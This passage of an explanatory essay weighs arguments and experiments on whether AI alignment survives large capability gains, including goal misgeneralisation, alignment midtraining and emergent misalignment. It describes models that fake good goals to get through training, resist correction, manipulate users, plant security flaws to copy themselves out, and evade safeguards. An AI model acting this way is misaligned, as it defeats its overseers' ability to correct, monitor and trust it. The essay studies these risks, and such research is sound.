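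Counterargument 7 is that sharp jumps in capability won't happen in the fields that matter. Companies will work hard on everything with economic value, including bioengineering, psychology and AI research, so there won't be much unused capability for a single advance to unlock. Developers could then test alignment techniques on each system before relying on them for a slightly stronger one, and gradually turn shallow techniques into deep ones.

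The record up to late 2025 supports the premise about capabilities. Shah worked with the research group Epoch AI to combine scores from many benchmarks into one measure, starting in 2020. Progress on that measure looks steady, according to host Rob Wiblin's summary of the 2026 interview. A combined measure can still hide a jump in a single skill, and that jump might be enough to defeat a particular safeguard.

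Shah expects progress to stay smooth relative to its inputs, mainly computing power and research labour, but not necessarily over time. If AI systems took over much of the research, the supply of labour could grow very quickly. Developers would still pass through each intermediate level of capability, but the time they have at each level to discover that a technique has stopped working might shrink from a year to weeks.

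He also told 80,000 Hours that a model's inclinations can change much more between versions than its abilities do, because small changes late in training can have large effects on inclinations. Google DeepMind is willing to rely on tests of an earlier model to judge whether a new one has dangerous abilities, provided there is a margin of safety. Shah would not rely on earlier tests for a safety case that depends on the model having good intentions. This seriously qualifies counterargument 7, because developers have to examine each new model to find out what it is inclined to do.

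A commenter on Byrnes's review cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the computing power needed for pretraining rises as the twentieth power of the desired accuracy. A ten per cent gain in accuracy would then take about 6.7 times as much computing power (1.1²⁰). The commenter inferred that capabilities should grow gradually unless AI begins to improve itself, and that techniques that work on one model should usually work on a slightly more capable successor.

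Byrnes replied that the commenter was measuring the wrong thing. He said language models had improved because people kept giving them more layers, more data and better training. He uses "sharp left turn" to mean the point at which an AI can come up with ideas, judge which are sound and build on them indefinitely without that help. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons this way, with much the same brains they had 100,000 years ago. In early 2025 Byrnes thought that no publicly available model could do this to any significant degree, so those models' good behaviour could not settle whether alignment would keep pace. He expects the transition to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, but expects people to waste that time.

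### Asking the model to keep its own goals

Developers' techniques might fail during a sharp left turn, so one option is to find a model with beneficial goals beforehand and rely on it to preserve those goals as it becomes more capable. In November 2022, Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind described this as the most promising plan they knew of. A model with a goal has a reason to make sure its future versions share that goal, which is also why a misaligned model would resist correction.

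The order of events matters. A model that understands its own situation while it still has bad goals may pretend to have good ones in order to get through training. The team therefore wanted the good goals to come first, and proposed a search with these rules:

| What developers find | What they do next |
|---|---|
| The model understands its situation but has no clear goals | Restart the search |
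| The model has harmful goals or shows early signs of deception | Restart the search |
| A jump in capability is coming and the model's goals are not yet good | Restart the search |
| The model has good goals but doesn't yet understand its situation | Train it to understand its situation |

Every rule depends on detecting something inside the model, but the team acknowledged that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could not yet identify complex goals. Deceptive models might also greatly outnumber good ones.

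The second stage requires a model that can think about its goals before it becomes a powerful general planner. The team found this plausible because predicting a change in one's goals is easier than achieving them. Many people can foresee that a trip to Las Vegas might turn them into gamblers, even if they are poor planners in general. A model that foresaw damage to its goals could avoid the ways of thinking likely to cause it. But it might miss subtle changes, or lack the deep understanding of human wishes it would need to preserve the right thing.

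One commenter objected that the plan guards against the wrong danger. The model could keep its old goals through the turn and still stop doing what people want, because that was never the best way to achieve those goals. For example, a model that aims for satisfied customers might begin by solving their problems, then switch to manipulating them once it finds that this satisfies them with less effort.

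Krakovna answered that she counted extending goals correctly as part of preserving them, and agreed that this was a significant challenge. She expected that a model sufficiently committed to being helpful would ask people how to apply its goals when its understanding of the world changed. In another reply, apparently one of her co-authors acknowledged that the plan relies heavily on the assumption that the model's goals are good to begin with. Krakovna's answer works if the model's goal is to help people in the sense they intend. If its goal is a close substitute, it may ask for feedback only where that serves the substitute. The plan might therefore preserve alignment through the turn, but developers still have to find the right goal first.

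### Rohin Shah's view in 2026

Shah thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible enough to justify a lot of work, but he doesn't expect it by default. He told 80,000 Hours that he accepts Yudkowsky's explanation of how misaligned goals could arise, but doesn't see why Yudkowsky considers them extremely likely rather than just plausible.

One of Shah's reasons concerns the length of training tasks. If flawed rewards teach a model to deceive, the natural prediction is that it will try to get a high score by the end of the task. He expects developers to train on tasks lasting a week or perhaps a month, not a year. A plan to take over the world would normally need a goal that extends much further into the future. Shah grants that habits learned on short tasks might generalise to long ones, but says this shouldn't be the default prediction.

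He draws little comfort from the good behaviour of current models. He originally worried about systems whose arguments people cannot follow and whose reasoning they cannot monitor, and he thought AI had not yet reached that point. His confidence comes more from expecting many of the problems to appear early enough to work on. At some point, though, systems will become powerful enough to take over, and safeguards will have to keep working then, even against a system that has been waiting for that moment.

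Google DeepMind's planning follows from this. Shah's team usually plans between three months and five years ahead and doesn't try to solve every problem of superintelligence in advance. If AI speeds up capabilities research, he expects that developers can use the same systems to speed up alignment research, as long as they are willing to devote the computing power to it. This answers the argument that capabilities will receive far more effort, though it depends on companies choosing to divide that effort differently. He is more worried that governments won't keep up.

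Shah wants companies to treat their own AI systems as untrusted insiders, with limited permissions and constant monitoring. He said he would change his mind considerably if that monitoring caught a model planting a security flaw so that it could copy itself out of the company.

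## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

Kumar's arguments 5 and 6 are based on evidence. Argument 5 is that human intelligence generalised far without staying aligned with what evolution was selecting for. Argument 6 uses demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. Kumar thought the first counts only to the extent that AI development resembles the evolution of intelligence, and he called the second weak support.

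### Did people outrun their optimisation target?

People usually describe evolution's target as inclusive genetic fitness, a measure of how well an organism spreads its genes through its own offspring and by helping relatives who share them. Soares points out that apes eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good. Apes couldn't reason about their genes. Humans eventually could, but they kept eating and having sex for the same reasons as before, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children.

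In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares separates two claims that people often confuse. The weaker one is that people regularly trade fitness against other things they value. He asks readers to imagine an offer to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculating module that serves their genes better. Hardly anyone would accept. Most parents also wouldn't feel that their children had lost nearly all their value by somehow moving from DNA to silicon.

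The stronger claim is that if an AI cared about goodness only in the way people care about genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Two goals that roughly agree in ordinary conditions can require very different actions from someone with the power to pursue either to an extreme. Soares considers the weaker claim uncontroversial but accepts that the stronger one is more open to argument.

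A commenter on Kumar's post objected that the argument is wrong about what evolution selected for. In the commenter's view, evolution could select only for things like being well fed, gaining status, having sex and raising children, all of which people still pursue. Sotala (2023) makes the same case at length in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. When soot blackened English cities, selection favoured dark peppered moths, and when the air cleared it favoured light ones again. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time, but the favoured trait keeps changing.

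Sotala also disputes the example of contraception, because people limited their families long before it existed. Anthropologists working among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Farmers, who can put children to work, have larger families than foragers. He concludes that people have always weighed children against other desires and still do. He takes this as, if anything, weak evidence that an AI's alignment would survive growth in its capabilities.

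One reply to Sotala granted that the old drives persist, but said that in modern conditions they no longer produce what selection favoured. An AI might likewise have wanted something strange from the start, and have pleased people only because they could switch it off. Once they no longer could, its behaviour would change completely even though its drive had stayed the same. Sotala accepted that a behaviour can outlive the purpose it was selected for, but he rejected the inference that an AI's behaviour will by default depart unrecognisably from its training goal.

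The two sides therefore disagree little about the facts of human behaviour. Evolution is one clear case in which a selection process produced minds that don't pursue its apparent target, but an AI developer can't use it to predict how far an AI's goals will differ from the ones it was trained towards.

### Pope's objection to the comparison

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, rejects the comparison altogether. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the human jump to a bottleneck that AI training doesn't have. He supposes that a brain makes two learning updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

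2 × 31,536,000 seconds a year × 20 years ≈ 1.26 billion updates

Evolution takes one step per generation. In other species, death wipes out almost everything an animal has learned, but humans found a way to pass some of it on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, each generation would pass on about 126,000 updates' worth of learning. From this, Pope estimates that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

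AI developers have no comparable amount of wasted learning to make use of, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run rather than into millions of small learners that they delete. Pope compares a developer who wanted to repeat the human jump to a car maker using landmines as hubcaps. He says the developer would have to give an inner learning process about a billion times more resources than the outer one, leave human values out of its training objective and let it run unsupervised.

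His argument about goals is separate. Each person learns from birth in the environment they grow up in, so ancient and modern humans are more like two training runs of the same design on different data. The difference between them is not a case of one system, trained on the savannah, failing in cities.

Pope's explanation of the speed of the human jump is persuasive, though one commenter pointed to a second jump that it doesn't obviously cover, in which farming societies rapidly outstripped other human groups that already had culture. Pope also concluded that forecasters should not cite evolution even as an illustration. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called this "quite a leap" in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), because the same standard would rule out most arguments from historical precedent.

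Pope also made a testable prediction. He listed eight alignment techniques, such as training on human feedback, and eleven recent advances in capability. He expected none of the advances to ruin any of the techniques, though he made an exception for techniques that depend on a model's internal structure. A commenter replied that the advances on the list were small and that larger ones were the real worry.

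### A designer in place of evolution

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he thinks a better comparison brings much of the worry back. He imagines a demigod called Ev who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. Ev gives them a brain that learns during life, along with innate drives such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests the design in Africa, adjusts it and leaves. Ev stands for the programmers and a human lifetime of learning stands for AI training, so Pope's point about separate training runs no longer applies.

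When Ev returns in 2025, the drives are all still there, as Sotala says, but she would still be astonished. People take drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them, and they satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. They don't bid their life savings for the chance to donate sperm. Ev never managed to make fitness an explicit goal, and this mattered more as people became more able to change their surroundings.

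Whether Ev should be pleased is a separate question. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell (2023) proposes a measure such as the number of copies of a gene, on which extinction is complete failure and scores zero. Humans clearly score higher. Byrnes replies that Ev is fictional, so readers can give her whatever final goal they like. The lesson for AI is that a careful designer who tested her work failed to foresee what it would come to want.

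A commenter on Byrnes's review thought Ev's instructions were far cruder than the ones developers give AI. Language models learn from court judgments, philosophy books and millions of anecdotes about how people reacted to one another, and some developers also train them on an explicit statement of how they should behave. This is a real difference, but Byrnes answers that detailed instructions still have to govern a system that keeps discovering options nobody described. He concedes more on supervision, because Ev left for 100,000 years while developers can watch their systems continuously. How much this supervision helps depends on how much progress the systems can make without people.

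### Autonomy and the mathematics of 2026

Byrnes ties the sharp left turn to three abilities: generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them without help. He thinks Pope concentrates on the first. Pope expects AI to need new experimental data before it can master a new field, which would make its progress easier to track. Byrnes answers that progress depends mainly on discernment, the ability to tell whether an idea makes sense, and that data is only an input. Some scientists learn far more than others from the same measurements. Discernment can also improve without any outside check, as it does in mathematicians who work for years with pen and paper.

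In January 2025, Byrnes thought that released models lacked the full set because, although they could often tell a good idea from a bad one, they didn't use that judgment to correct their permanent knowledge. He also noted that, as far as he knew, AI had not yet proved a long-standing conjecture on its own.

During 2026, AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics, so in that field they can generate and select ideas well enough to go beyond what any person knew. But Byrnes had singled out mathematics as a special case, because proof assistants (programs that check formal proofs) can supply perfect judgement from outside the AI. No program can do that for military strategy or running a business.

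The results also don't show that a system can keep building on its own ideas. A model that finds a proof doesn't become a better mathematician unless it retains what it learned or its developers train it on the result. A new theorem also gives a system few new things to want. The results are therefore strong evidence about capabilities, but they hardly test whether a system's motives would survive the kind of change that surprised Ev.

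Some optimists expect people to stay involved at every step and to clarify their wishes as new options appear. Byrnes thinks this describes how people used AI at the time, but not how they will use systems that can make progress on their own. He thinks plans to use AI to make alignment research ten times faster are circular, because he expects that only systems already past the dangerous transition could do this.

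Others hope that an AI will apply its inventiveness to the task it was given rather than to finding new ways of satisfying its own drives. Byrnes regards this as neither safe by default nor hopeless. A third hope is that developers will do what Ev couldn't and make the intended goal explicit in the AI's mind. Byrnes leans towards pessimism about this, because the goal would have to last through unlimited rounds of discovery without correction. He also mentions that developers could avoid the problem by giving AIs humanlike social and moral drives and accepting whatever they come to want, much as people entrust the future to the next generation.

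### CoinRun

The evidence from trained systems includes an experiment with CoinRun, a simple two-dimensional video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still skilfully reached the end of the level but often missed the coin. Kumar linked to this work in argument 6.

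Kumar and his colleagues later repeated this result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma, Kumar et al., 2022). They also found that modest variety in training prevented the failure. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level could collect them anywhere in a level. When the coin is always at the end in training, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward, but even a small shift in the coin's position makes their rewards differ.

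*CoinRun* (2023) shows that a success rate can mislead about what an agent is aiming for. A standard agent did not seek out the coin, yet it collected it in 59.13 per cent of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent, and the small difference could have come from the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Another agent, which kept learning in the changed levels without any information about reward, turned back for coins that the standard agent missed.

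The CoinRun experiment shows that a system can lose the intended goal while keeping its skills. It is weak evidence of how often this will happen in general-purpose models, and fixing the problem required researchers to know which two goals to separate.

### Stories about good and bad AI

Researchers can use language models to test whether a general disposition carries over. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked in *Alignment Pretraining* whether models behave badly partly because they were trained on so much text about AI behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying how much of the training text discussed aligned or misaligned AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI made misbehaviour more common, and extra documents about aligned AI cut misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training to make the models useful weakened these effects but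 did not remove them.

In March 2026 OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an attempt to scale up the idea. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining on large amounts of text and the later training that makes a model useful. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They midtrained the first on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents (about 340 million tokens) in which an AI chooses the aligned action, midtrained the second on the same number of documents in which an AI chooses the misaligned action, and skipped midtraining for the third. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training, and ended up about equally capable.

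| Tests, from nearest to furthest from the documents | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about fictional AI dilemmas | The version trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst |
| Seven chat tests, including deception and blackmail | The two midtrained versions scored about the same on five tests and won one each; both matched or beat the third version throughout |
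| Agent tests, including secret rule-breaking and impossible coding tasks | No significant difference on average |

The three versions kept their abilities while the benefit of the aligned documents didn't generalise far, which seems to support the claim that alignment doesn't generalise. The harm from the misaligned documents didn't generalise far either, which weakens that support. On one chat test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the version that had read about misbehaving AI even did better than the one that had read about good AI. OpenAI had no good explanation for this. One suggestion was that reading about either aligned or misaligned AI makes the subject more salient, which helps a model learn good behaviour faster in later training.

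The experiment tested only one kind of fictional document, at one stage of training, on one model. The researchers suggested that 340 million tokens may be too few, or that the documents may work better earlier in training. They also hadn't ruled out that the documents made models better at recognising tests. The design resembles the check Pope proposed in 2023, because it combines an alignment method with capability training and measures how much of the method's effect remains. Little of the effect remained, though it was weak to begin with.

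### Bad behaviour that spreads

Other training generalises too broadly. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They trained a well-behaved model on a small set of examples in which it wrote code with hidden security flaws. The model then became deceptive and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code.

Evans told Qureshi that a model may be inferring a character who would plausibly write such code. Pretraining text contains few people who sabotage programs but are otherwise kind and honest, so a generally malicious character fits the examples more easily. He added that this is not a full explanation, since networks can also memorise narrow habits.

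Adding good examples to the training data doesn't reliably help. Evans's team trained a model on poisonous seafood recipes mixed into a larger set of normal ones. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but it suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question specified the maritime industry. An ordinary safety test probably wouldn't include questions about the sea, so it could miss this behavior.

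This complicates Kumar's question, because here a disposition generalised further than the skill that the examples taught. A plausible reason for the contrast with OpenAI's result is that Evans's models were trained to behave badly themselves, in the last stage of training, whereas OpenAI's were trained on text about other AIs and then went through a long course of further training. No experiment has yet tested these differences separately.

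Evans expects narrow training in good behaviour to spread in the same way. That would favour the optimists, but developers want something much more exact than general goodness. He noted that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models takes about 100 pages to describe the desired behaviour, and almost any departure from it counts as a failure. If a model with a billion users seriously misbehaved with one in a thousand of them, it would affect a million people.

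AI agents broke rules and evaded safeguards in several incidents outside the laboratory in 2026, but an incident alone rarely shows whether a good goal failed to generalise or training had rewarded the wrong goal.

### What Soares said would count

Soares argued in 2022 that an AI's good answers to moral questions are not reassuring. He wrote that chimps learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this doesn't make an enhanced chimp any more likely to give up its hunger drive once it understands genetic fitness. The same argument applies to high scores on chat tests.

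The experiments since then haven't provided the technical understanding of intelligence that he said might change his mind. OpenAI couldn't explain its most surprising result, and Evans thinks researchers still lack a rigorous account of how to produce reliably aligned models.

The capability thresholds Soares mentioned are harder to judge. The ability to do original mathematics at the 2026 level is a reasonable candidate, and someone who expected that level of ability to bring danger should now be less confident. But Soares didn't specify the thresholds, and the turn he described extended well beyond mathematics. He wrote that full superintelligence without a turn would convince him, but too late to be useful.

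*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay an Anthropic researcher published in late 2025, offers a more specific standard. The researcher considers current models fairly well aligned and thinks the reasons for expecting difficulty have hardly been tested. People could still read and judge what a model had done, and the misaligned characters found so far were easy to catch. In early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment arising in pretraining at 5 to 10 per cent, and he has since lowered it to 1 to 5 per cent.

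His largest worry, which he had put at 20 to 25 per cent, was extensive training on tasks that reward influencing the world over long periods, such as running a company. In late 2025 he thought developers had done little of this. If a model stayed honest after such training, on work its overseers could not check directly, that would be better evidence against Soares than any result so far. The evidence in Soares's favour has the same limitation, since neither the CoinRun agent nor the model with the seafood recipes had been through anything like a sharp left turn.
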